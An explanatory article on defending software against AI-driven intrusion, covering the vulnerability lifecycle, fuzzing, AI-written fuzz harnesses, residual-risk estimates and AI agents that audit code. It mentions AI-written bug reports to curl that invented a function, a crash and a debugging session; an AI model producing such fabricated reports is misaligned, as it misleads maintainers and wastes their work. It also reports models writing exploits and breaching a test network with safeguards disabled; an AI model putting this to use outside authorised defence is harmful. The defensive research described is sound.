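# AI fuzz testing, formal verification and stricter compilers as defences against AI-driven intrusion

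## Software flaws and the ways of removing them

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids, such as handing over private records or running a stranger's code. Programmers introduce these flaws by accident. For decades, a fairly small number of specialists found them through slow work, some to repair them and others to break in. AI systems now do much of that work for both defenders and attackers, often in hours. Fuzz testing, formal verification and stricter compilers are older techniques for removing flaws or limiting the damage they do, and engineers increasingly combine them with AI, hoping to fix software before attackers get to it.

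The CVE Program, which keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, counts a weakness as a vulnerability if someone can use it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to leak secrets, change data without permission or stop a service. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a bug with no effect on security should not count, but an insecure default setting should, even if the code works as its author intended.

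### One flaw, from the line of code to the installed update

Suppose that many websites and phone apps use the same free image library to open photographs. Each photograph can carry a caption, and the file format puts the caption's length in bytes just before it. The library is written in C, which leaves memory management to the programmer. Its code sets aside 64 bytes for the caption, reads the length, and copies that many bytes from the file without checking whether the length exceeds 64.

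For years this does no harm, because real captions are short. Then the library reads a file in which the number is 5,000. It copies 5,000 bytes into a space for 64, and the other 4,936 overwrite whatever the program stored next to that space in memory. The program probably needed those values, so it crashes.

An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Here it would be a photograph whose surplus bytes someone has chosen so that the program carries out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Turning a crash into an exploit is usually harder than causing the crash. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps separately at the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They gave the company's model Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code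 from web pages, and had it work back to the flaws. They counted a crash only if the same input did not crash the repaired version. They counted an exploit only if it also read a secret from a file that the engine should never be able to reach. The model produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and exploits for 8. On 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where it had no source code to read, it produced 18 crashes and 8 exploits. The Firefox tests ran against the engine alone, so they do not show that the model could take over a complete browser.

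Now suppose that the person who finds the caption flaw means well. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of this sort, divides what follows into phases that usually come in this order:

- **Discovery.** A researcher notices that the odd photograph crashes the library.
- **Reporting.** The researcher tells the library's maintainers in private and gives them time to act before publishing anything, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.
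- **Validation.** The maintainers reproduce the crash and decide how urgent it is beside their other reports.
- **Remediation.** They write and test a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. In this case it is one line, which rejects any caption longer than 64 bytes.
- **Public awareness.** They release the new version and announce what it repairs.
- **Deployment.** Every website and app maker that uses the library takes in the new version, and the apps' users install the update.

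A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about and so cannot be repairing. After it is announced, it becomes an N-day, and anyone who has not yet installed the patch is still exposed. Xiao and colleagues consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since the patch shows where the flaw was. Maintainers cannot easily avoid this, because publishing the patch for users also makes it available to attackers.

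The patch can also be wrong. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns against repairs that "patch the exploit", blocking one route to the flaw without fixing its cause. For instance, the library's maintainers might check the caption length when a user uploads a picture but forget that a bulk import tool calls the same copying code. Defenders can usefully test the repaired version by having an AI system attack it, but CSET points out that a failed attack does not prove the software is secure.

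A software flaw normally gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue with an identifier and a description, so that people discussing the flaw know they mean the same one. People often use the number of records to measure how insecure software is, but the CVE Program's rules make this risky. A flaw should get an identifier whether or not a fix exists. A hundred products that share the same faulty code share a single record. If a patch is incomplete, the remaining hole may count as a new vulnerability with its own record. Flaws in software that was never publicly available, such as a bank's internal systems, should get none. The total therefore depends on how hard people have searched and what they chose to publish, as well as on how many flaws there were to find.

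### Memory-safety flaws and logic flaws

The caption flaw is a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Overrunning a space, as here, is one kind. Another is use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it for other uses.

A logic flaw breaks no rule about memory. For example, an online shop that lets customers view their old invoices might check that a visitor has logged in, but not that the requested invoice belongs to that visitor. Any customer could then read everyone else's invoices. The program runs as written and does not crash. Recognising the fault requires knowing that invoices are private, and that rule may appear nowhere in the code.

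This difference matters for almost every method of defence, because a machine can detect a crash without understanding what the program is for, but without that understanding it cannot distinguish a leaked invoice from a correct one. CSET notes that even a fuzzer run by an AI system finds only certain types of flaw, and that it cannot reason through faults that appear only when an application interacts with other systems.

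Memory-safety flaws tend to be harder for attackers to exploit than simple flaws in web applications. According to CSET, exploits for the simple web flaws often take a few lines of code, while exploiting a memory-safety flaw in a C program may require careful control over how the program arranges its memory, despite protections that randomise its layout. CSET also judged that language models become less reliable as exploits become more complex. The drop from 14 crashes to 8 exploits on Firefox still reflects this, but the 8 exploits show that the strongest models can now write complex ones too.

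### What "AI-driven intrusion" means

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code search, a compiler or a debugger, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. In an AI-driven intrusion, agents do much of the searching and breaking in, while a person picks the target and may do little else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that organisations in several sectors are already reporting such incidents. The attackers mostly use agent software that others wrote for authorised security testing, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the agency, these tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run, but are noisy and therefore easy to detect for now.

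"Machine speed" is the common shorthand for doing in hours work that used to take skilled people weeks. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of this pace. The institute built a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike in its earlier exercises, planted no way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled broke through the network in every run they completed, without human help. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median cost for the stronger model was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. However, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows that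 the models could find and follow a path through a well-kept network, but AISI did not test whether they could do so against defenders who were responding.

Language models are good at finding vulnerabilities partly because, as CSET notes, most of those discovered each year are variants of known patterns, and a truly new class is rare. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of unchecked lengths is well placed to notice another. This helps anyone who runs the model, including defenders.

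### Three kinds of defence

No tool can accurately list all the flaws in every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is true of all programs or of none. CSET observes that AI does not remove this limit. However, the limit applies to a single procedure that must always answer correctly for all programs, and each practical method makes progress by giving up part of that requirement.

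**Testing** looks for flaws without guaranteeing that it will find them all. It includes fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Here it also includes agents that read code in search of mistakes. A fuzzer aimed at the image library would feed it malformed photographs until one with an oversized length crashed it. The maintainers could then run that file themselves to confirm that the flaw exists. A week without a crash would show only that the files tried so far did no visible harm. There are more than 10<sup>240</sup> different files of just 100 bytes, so even a fuzzer that chooses its inputs well can try only a tiny share of them.

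**Stricter compilers and safer languages** deal with a whole class of flaws at once, but they restrict the programmer or slow the program slightly. A compiler translates source code into the finished program. It can be set to refuse risky code or to add checks that operate while the program runs. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java have checks of this kind built in. If the library's author had used one, the length comparison would still be missing, but the program would stop before the copy overwrote neighbouring memory. A hostile photograph could still halt the program but could not take it over. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency regard memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of flaw, according to CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025). Wherever the checks apply, they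 prevent every overrun from reaching other memory, including overruns that nobody has discovered, but they do not stop the shop's invoices from leaking.

**Proof**, or formal verification, takes a great deal of work for each program. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For the image library, it might be that the caption code never writes outside its 64 bytes. The proof then treats the length as an unknown number *n* and reasons about all its values together. If *n* is at most 64, the copy fits. If *n* is greater than 64, the repaired code rejects the file and copies nothing. Those two cases cover every possible photograph. With the original code, the proof of the second case fails at the point where the check is missing. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step.

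A completed proof establishes that the stated fault cannot occur, provided its assumptions are true. These assumptions, which engineers call the trusted base, include the model of the processor and the soundness of the proof checker. The proof also covers only the stated fault. Proof can rule out logic flaws that a safer language does not prevent, such as a shop showing a customer someone else's invoice, but somebody must first think of the rule and write it down. A proof about memory does not reveal that a rule about invoices is missing.

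### From finding flaws to preventing break-ins

Announcements about security tools tend to conflate three claims: that the tool finds flaws, that the software then has fewer of them, and that fewer break-ins follow. Each claim needs its own evidence, because good evidence for one can leave the next unproven.

It is easiest to show that a tool finds flaws, because maintainers can confirm each report, but confirmed flaws may remain unrepaired. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the company had found with it were still unpatched. Even a long list of repairs is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Removing 500 flaws matters much more in a program that had 600 than in one that had 50,000, and developers keep adding new code that may contain more. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC,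 said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That count does not show how much safer the kernel has become.

Removing software flaws will not necessarily reduce break-ins either, because attackers have other ways in. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common starting point, ahead of stolen credentials, but more than two thirds of breaches began some other way. Flawless software would not stop an intruder who has the password. Attackers also do not need zero-days while old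 flaws remain unpatched. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said that for the most part they are "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, as Matthews (2026) reported in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Installing existing patches does more to prevent those attacks than finding new flaws.

Attack figures have not closely tracked the figures for flaws. At the start of November 2026, British officials had seen record numbers of vulnerabilities found and fixed, but no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, all through familiar weaknesses. We can't tell from this whether the summer's patches worked, because we don't know how many break-ins there would have been without them.

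## How fuzzing works and what language models add to it

Fuzzing requires less understanding of a program than any other method of searching it for flaws, and a fuzzer can often try thousands of inputs a second. When researchers introduced the method in the early 1990s, the inputs were random. Modern fuzzers still depend on chance, but they use the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next. Language models mostly do preparatory work that engineers used to do by hand, and they have helped a great deal with some parts of it and hardly at all with others.

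### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they build on inputs that increase code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. To fuzz the image library with the unchecked caption length, an engineer first writes a harness, a small program that receives bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the code under test. The library needs a harness because it is a set of functions that other programs call and cannot run on its own. The harness might pass the bytes to the function that opens a photograph, then release the memory. The fuzzer won't test the function that rotates photographs unless the harness calls it.

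The engineer then compiles the library with two additions. One records which parts of the code each input runs. The other is a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop the program as soon as they detect an error. Without a sanitizer, a caption of 70 bytes might overwrite six bytes that the program happens not to need, and the run would look normal. With one, the program stops when the copy goes past the 64th byte, and the engineer gets a report of the line responsible. These checks slow the program considerably, so engineers normally leave them out of the version they release.

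The fuzzer also needs some starting inputs, known as seeds. A few dozen ordinary photographs would do. They already follow the rules of the file format, which random bytes almost never do. From here the fuzzer runs unattended and repeats one cycle:

1. It picks one of its saved inputs.
2. It mutates that input, for instance by flipping a bit, overwriting a byte or replacing a number with the largest value that fits.
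3. It runs the harness on the result.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer saves it for further mutation. Some fuzzers also save an input that runs the same code many more times than before.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer sets the input aside for a person or another program to examine.

Eventually a mutation turns a small caption length into a large one, and the sanitizer stops the program. One flaw can produce hundreds of crashing files, so engineers use tools that group the crashes by where the program failed and shrink each file to the smallest version that still causes the crash. The maintainers then receive a short list of files.

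Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, consider the second step arguably the most important, because a fuzzer cannot explore code that none of its inputs reach. According to their survey, the cycle tends to stall when the parts of an input must agree with one another, as in a series of network messages, because random changes usually break such an input. It also tends to stall at long chains of conditions, which random changes rarely satisfy all at once.

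### Guessing a 32-bit number

A textbook case shows the value of feedback. Suppose a program reaches a flaw only if a four-byte (32-bit) number in the input has one exact value. Each byte can take 256 values, so a blind guess has one chance in 256<sup>4</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, of being right.

Now suppose the program checks the four bytes one after another, and the fuzzer can detect how far each attempt got. It can find the first byte in at most 256 tries, keep it, and go on to the second. Finding the whole number takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

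Real fuzzers are less orderly, because they change bytes at random places. In a talk on the efficiency of fuzzing, Böhme (2023) worked through the example of a program that reads four characters and fails only on "bad!". Starting from a random input, the fuzzer must pick the right position out of four and the right value out of 256, which takes about 1,024 tries on average. It saves the result, so it now has two saved inputs and picks the better one only half the time. The second character therefore takes about 2,048 tries. The third and fourth take about 3,072 and 4,096, for a total of roughly 10,000. A fuzzer that more often picks the saved inputs whose paths through the program have been run least needs only about 4,000.

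Böhme's computer made 4 billion blind guesses in 6.3 seconds because the program was so small. But blind guessing quickly becomes impractical as the value gets longer. At the same speed, guessing an eight-byte value would take more than 800 years. With feedback, it would take about 74,000 tries by the same arithmetic.

But processors normally compare all four bytes in a single instruction, so an input with three correct bytes runs exactly the same code as an input with none, and the fuzzer discards it. AFL++, a widely used free fuzzer, has optional compiler settings that address this by splitting comparisons of large values into a series of smaller ones.

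A more direct approach is to analyse the program, work out the condition at each branch and calculate an input that satisfies it. In Böhme's example, this would find the failing input after about three attempts, and in principle it could prove that a program has no failing input. But each attempt takes much longer. Böhme found that if the analysis takes too long for each input, plain random testing finds more flaws in the same time, and that a coverage-guided fuzzer does better than either in this example.

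### Harnesses written by language models

A fuzzer can test thousands of inputs while a language model writes one, so it rarely makes sense to put a model inside the fuzzing loop. Models are more useful for work that engineers do once per target, especially writing harnesses. Writing them was the main bottleneck at OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously and report flaws privately to maintainers. In 2023 the service covered only about 30% of a project's code on average, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Brings AI Magic to Fuzz Testing With Eye-Opening Results*, because nobody had written harnesses for the rest.

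Google's engineers built a system that finds poorly covered code, prompts a model to write a harness, tries to compile it and sends any error messages back to the model for another attempt. In the first experiments, projects gained between 1.5 and 31 percentage points of coverage. The XML parser tinyxml2 gained the most, going from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to get the same result, and so several years to do it for all the projects in the service.

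By late 2024 the model was also running its harnesses, fixing those that didn't work properly and sorting the crashes. Google reported more than 370,000 lines of new coverage across 272 projects, and 26 new vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed these projects for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, the library behind much of the internet's encryption, and had probably been there for two decades. Google judged that the existing harnesses could not have found it.

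AI-written harnesses have since become routine. Google's generator, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, is part of the OSS-Fuzz platform, and many open-source projects use it, according to *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (2026), which presents a newer rival. OSS-Fuzz has reported tens of thousands of bugs since it began. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google would attach AI-written patches to its reports of memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects. They also explained that Google still fuzzes, even though AI agents can find flaws by reading code, because agents often raise false alarms and running the best models continuously over large amounts of code costs more than most projects can afford. Fuzzing is cheap by comparison, and Google puts its rate of false alarms near zero.

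That low rate depends on the harness, because a crash may come from a fault in the harness rather than in the library. Suppose a model writes a harness that opens a photograph without first calling the library's set-up function. The program may crash on every file, but no real application would make that mistake, so an attacker could never cause the crash with a photograph.

Human-written harnesses have such faults too. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, published in April 2026, describes a research team's audit of 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running. The team checked whether each harness was free of bugs, called the library's functions in the right order, used routes open to an attacker and tested code worth attacking. It proposed 53 repairs, 45 of which have passed verification or gone into the projects. Two of the broken harnesses had kept fuzzing from finding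 real flaws, including a 25-year-old one in OpenSSL.

The team then used the same four criteria to generate new harnesses, producing 472 in two weeks for 58 libraries connected with Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. It reported 30 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers had confirmed 16 by publication. It also discarded 52 crashes that failed its own checks and would otherwise have given maintainers more bad reports than good ones.

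Research groups have since published many harness generators, but their claims of higher coverage need some caution because a fuzzer's results vary from run to run and a model writes a different harness each time. *FuzzAgent* (2026) measured both effects by having each system generate its harnesses five times and fuzzing each set five times for 24 hours, for a total of 25 runs per library. The harnesses caused more of the variation than the fuzzing did. This may explain why the paper's results differ from an earlier comparison of two generators. PromeFuzz's developers had found that it covered 1.22 times as many code branches as the older PromptFuzz, but *FuzzAgent* measured only 0.95 times as many on the 15 libraries that both generators could handle. If a comparison repeats the fuzzing but generates the harnesses only once, its result may be mostly due to chance.

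The method also works better for some programming languages than others. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) describes a set of agents whose harnesses for five Java libraries were competitive with those already in OSS-Fuzz. The paper also reports that attempts to use OSS-Fuzz-Gen on the same code produced no working harness, mainly because the tool failed to process the model's output.

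### Starting inputs, grammars and extra checks

A language model can also supply better starting inputs. Its training data includes descriptions of most common file formats, so it can write a valid sample with an unusual feature that an engineer's seeds lack. For complicated formats, it can write a generator, a program that produces any number of valid files. Yu and colleagues describe G2Fuzz, a system that uses a model to write generators for images, audio and PDF documents when AFL++ stops making progress. The model makes large changes in structure, and AFL++ then makes small changes to each file.

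Fuzzing network software often benefits from a grammar, a set of rules for what a valid message looks like. Engineers used to write these grammars from the published standards. ChatAFL has a language model extract the rules from the standards and prompts it for new messages whenever coverage stops rising. Yu and colleagues report that such methods tend to raise coverage early in a run. They also list recurring failures: models invent rules, produce inputs that are too similar and write harnesses that do not work.

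Models can also help a fuzzer detect more kinds of fault. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the written description of a programming task and had it write a harness with checks suited to that task. The harness checked for crashes, and also for programs that ran too long, gave different answers to the same input or produced numbers too large for the space set aside for them. SAFuzz also estimated how likely each program was to be faulty and allocated fuzzing time accordingly.

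The researchers tested it on 1,152 AI-written solutions to 96 programming puzzles. Half of the solutions came from instructions that deliberately invited mistakes. Of the programs the system flagged as risky, 85.7% were faulty, compared with 77.9% for an earlier predictor, and the fuzzing took 1.71 times less time. However, puzzles suit this method unusually well because each comes with a complete statement of what the program should do, which most real software lacks.

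### AIJon and the limits of guidance

Some code gives a fuzzer no useful feedback, however good the harness is. The standard example is a program that reads a series of moves through a maze and fails when the player reaches the goal. Within a few runs, the fuzzer has tried all four directions and hit a wall. After that, an input that ends one step from the goal runs the same code as an input that never leaves the start, so the fuzzer discards both.

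An annotation, an extra line in the program, can solve this by giving the fuzzer another signal, in this case the player's coordinates. The fuzzer then saves every input that reaches a new square, and works its way across the maze. A system called IJON introduced the idea in 2020, using annotations written by experts, and found 10 flaws that other leading tools had missed in a set of test programs. Fuzzing researchers came to see annotations as effective, but nobody had tested them on a large scale because each one took an expert's time.

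*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that obstacle by having language models write the annotations. GPT-4.1 proposed them and o3 reviewed them. In an early trial on the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, the fuzzer completed 18 of 28 levels, in about the same time overall whether the annotations came from the model or from IJON's creators.

The researchers then used Magma, a benchmark of nine real C and C++ programs containing 138 deliberately inserted flaws, all modelled on past flaws in those programs. Plain AFL++ reached the location of 72 of these within 24 hours. An input can reach a flaw without triggering it, as when the image library reads a caption too short to overrun its memory. The researchers therefore tested whether annotations at those 72 places would help the fuzzer trigger the flaws. Each arrangement used two processor cores and ran ten times, for 24 hours each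 time. In the first, both cores ran plain AFL++. In the second, one core ran AFL++ with annotations and the other ran it without, and the two exchanged useful inputs.

Plain AFL++ triggered 38 flaws. With the models' annotations, it triggered 34 of those and no others. The annotations made the fuzzer faster at triggering 16 of the 34 and slower on the other 18.

To test whether poor annotations were to blame, the researchers wrote their own for all 72 flaws. With these, the fuzzer triggered 37. It found two that plain AFL++ had missed, missed three that plain AFL++ had found, and was faster on only 14 of the 35 that both triggered. Current models are much stronger than the 2025 models tested, but a stronger model would probably not have changed the result much, because expert annotations did no better than plain AFL++ either.

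The better explanation is that a fuzzer can only do a limited number of runs. Each annotation makes it save more inputs that lead to the same place, and mutations of those inputs crowd out others. For example, with expert annotations the fuzzer missed one flaw in an XML library. It reached the flaw's location only about 400,000 times in a day, compared with almost 7 million times for plain AFL++. In an image library, the annotated fuzzer reached the location of a flaw about 4 million times before triggering it, and almost 60 million times afterwards, although there was nothing left to find there.

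The researchers also annotated one flaw at a time, on 15 separate copies of the SQLite database program, and the results were still mixed. The fuzzer triggered two flaws that it had missed with all the model's annotations present, but in fewer than half of the runs, so this may have been chance. Some annotations gave no information. At one location, 2,978 of the 2,995 saved inputs produced the same value for the tracked variable.

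Annotations had an advantage in one way, because the researchers knew where the flaws were and put the annotations there. Someone looking for unknown flaws would also have to guess where to put them. The result is consistent with the gains from AI-written harnesses, because those let a fuzzer test code that it could not test before, while the annotations in this test only redistributed its effort over code that it was already reaching.

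### What fuzzing cannot certify

A program can have flaws even when tests cover all of its code. In the image library, any photograph with an ordinary caption runs the faulty copying line. One such picture is enough to cover the line without revealing the flaw, which depends on the value of the length. Google's engineers met a real case in cJSON, a library for reading data files, when a harness written by a model found a new vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already fuzzed. The same lines can behave differently under different settings or after different earlier calls.

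A fuzzer also misses logic flaws such as the online shop's leaked invoices, which neither crash the program nor set off a check.

Within these limits, it is possible to say something about a fuzzing run that found nothing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to see from how many they have seen only once. If a fuzzer has run *n* inputs, and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has produced, then the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour is about

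*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

Suppose a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs through a program, and they have taken 50 different paths, 44 of them many times and 6 only once. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 6 / 10,000, or 0.06%, so finding one should take about 1,700 more inputs. This is reasonable because if we removed one of the 10,000 inputs at random and ran it again as if it were new, its path would be unfamiliar only if no other input had taken it. That is true of exactly 6 of the 10,000 inputs.

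Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had appeared only once. Each further input therefore had about a 7 in a million chance of revealing a new path, which works out to one every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. Because a first crash would count as a new behaviour, the figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new flaw, and an engineer can use it to decide when to stop.

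But the estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its seeds, and only faults that its sanitizer can detect. It also applies only to inputs chosen at random. If one input in a hundred billion exposes a vulnerability, the fuzzer will probably never find it, but an attacker who has read the code can construct it deliberately.

The statistics are also less straightforward for coverage-guided fuzzers, whose odds of finding a flaw change as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, a later paper by Böhme and others, argues that nobody can directly estimate such a fuzzer's chance of finding a flaw, and that its chance of reaching new code is the best available upper limit.

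*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) showed that *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* can be far too high. In the libjpeg-turbo test, each input followed exactly one path. If engineers count small blocks of code instead, a single input can add many to *f*<sub>1</sub>. In one of the paper's examples, the first input runs 23 blocks, so *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* equals 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one block no other input had run, and divide that number by *n*. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth. An engineer who relied on the older formula would have wasted seven times as much testing time before deciding to stop.

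### The rising cost of each new flaw

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) found that running a fuzzer on more computers is an inefficient way to find new flaws once it has stopped finding them. The paper analysed more than four years' worth of processor time from two popular fuzzers run on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halves the time a fuzzer takes to find the same flaws again, but finding one additional flaw in the original time may require twice as many machines, and the next may require doubling them again.

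This is because flaws differ enormously in how often a random input triggers them. Suppose, to simplify, that one input in a million triggers the first flaw, one in 2 million the second, one in 4 million the third, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then tends to reveal about one more flaw. Finding about ten more flaws takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many inputs.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by taking the times recorded in ordinary runs and dividing them by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly, so real machines would do worse. Most of the simulated runs were also short, often 45 minutes, so the exact rate may not hold for a service that runs for years.

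The finding is partly encouraging for defenders. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes for a month on 25,000 machines and finds no new flaws, then moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five more critical flaws and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month.

This protection lasts only while the attacker uses the same fuzzer in the same way. A new harness or new seeds change which flaws are easy to trigger, which is how AI-written harnesses could find 26 vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had been testing for years. A different search method changes this even more. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared six months of results from Google's JavaScript fuzzer and its AI agent on the same code and found that only a quarter of the flaws overlapped.

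## AI agents that search code for flaws

A fuzzer can find a flaw without any explanation of why the program might fail. An agent works more like a human auditor. It reads the code, guesses at a particular mistake and writes a test to check the guess. Each attempt takes much longer than a fuzzer's, so an agent makes far fewer, but it can aim each one at code that looks wrong.

### From a guess to a failing test

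Suppose the maintainers of the image library ask an agent to look for memory-safety flaws. The agent searches the source files for places that copy data and opens the function that reads captions. It finds no check on the caption's length, so it guesses that a photograph with a 5,000-byte caption will make the line that copies the caption write outside the memory reserved for it.

It then writes a script that builds such a photograph, compiles the library with a sanitizer and opens the file. If the sanitizer stops the program at the predicted line, the agent keeps the finding and attaches the photograph to its report. If the library rejects the file, the agent looks for the reason. The photograph may lack something the format requires, in which case the agent corrects the script and tries again. If another function already rejects captions longer than 64 bytes, no photograph could exploit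 the copying line, and the agent should drop the guess even though the line looks dangerous on its own.

Researchers at Anthropic call a tool that checks an agent's work in this way a "task verifier". *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's Claude models work best with one, because its feedback lets them revise an attempt until it succeeds.

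The test also protects maintainers from invented flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) debunked an AI-written report that named a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen and quoted a made-up debugging session. Such reports wore the maintainers down, and curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026. If a report includes an input that crashes the program, a maintainer can at least check the claim by running the program on that input.

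But a crash does not show that a flaw matters for security. Stenberg found that AI-written reports had become technically accurate by the autumn of 2026 but were still often wrong about security. Someone who knows how people use the software has to judge whether an attacker could cause the crash and benefit from it.

### Checksums and complicated formats

Many file formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file so that programs can detect damage. If the image library verified a 32-bit checksum before reading the caption, almost any change a fuzzer made to a photograph would make the checksum wrong, and the library would reject the file before reaching the faulty line. Splitting the comparison into single bytes works well for a fixed value but helps much less here, because every later change to the photograph also changes the correct checksum.

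An agent can read how the library calculates the checksum and have its script do the same calculation for each photograph it builds. Engineers can also program a fuzzer to do this, or remove the check from the version they test, but someone first has to notice that the checksum is blocking the fuzzer.

Agents have a similar advantage with complicated formats. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes an experiment that combined agents with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs. The models were good at building valid ZIP archives and XML documents, and the fuzzer was fast. Seven vulnerabilities in the team's benchmark turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together.

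### Flaws that do not crash

Logic flaws, such as the one that leaked the online shop's invoices, need a different kind of test. An agent would have to create two customers, log in as one and request the other's invoice. If the request succeeds, the agent has confirmed the suspected flaw, provided that invoices are meant to be private. A shop that serves businesses might deliberately let colleagues see each other's invoices.

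Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic flaws, and the simplest methods worked best.

Another approach is to write down the rules that the program should follow. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay from Imperial College London, discusses CODE-AUGUR, a system in which a language model adds short statements to the source code about what must be true at each point. In the shop's code, one statement might be that the invoice belongs to the customer who is logged in. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes a statement false. A violation stops the program, so the fuzzer can detect it like any other crash. The essay favours splitting the work this way partly because agents cost so much to run on very large programs.

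### Old flaws as starting points

A repaired flaw is often a good starting point for an agent, because programmers tend to repeat mistakes and a repair may cover only one instance. Google's agent, Big Sleep, grew out of this observation. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-days, had seen attackers repeatedly exploit variants of patched vulnerabilities. In a passage quoted by Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the team concluded that fuzzing was not catching these variants, while attackers could find them by hand with reasonable effort.

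In 2024, Big Sleep found a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before it reached a release. Google's researchers then spent 150 hours of processor time fuzzing for the same flaw without finding it, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. At the time, Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far weaker than current models.

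Google has not published how Big Sleep works in detail. Park and Yun (2026), at KAIST, a university in South Korea, built a comparable system called AFuzz and described it in full in *Agentic Fuzzing*. AFuzz starts from a report of an old flaw. Its agents work out the flaw's underlying cause, look for other places in the code where the same cause could produce a new flaw, and test each suspicion by writing and running a small program.

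One of AFuzz's discoveries shows why AI agents can find flaws that other methods miss. An old flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, was in a compiler called Maglev, which stored a count in 16 bits. Numbers above 65,535 don't fit in 16 bits and wrap around, so 66,000 becomes 66,000 − 65,536 = 464. AFuzz found that Turboshaft, another of V8's compilers, had the same flaw. Later steps in the compiler relied on the wrong count and could reach outside the memory they were supposed to use. The developers had written a check for this, but it ran only in test versions, not in the browser people install.

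The two flaws have the same cause but little else in common. JavaScript code triggers the first, while the second requires WebAssembly, a lower-level format that browsers also run. A fuzzer making small changes to the first flaw's test program would be very unlikely to reach the second. A tool that searches for similar-looking code would also miss it, because the two compilers store the count differently. Big Sleep had reported the Maglev flaw, but the Turboshaft one stayed undiscovered until AFuzz found it.

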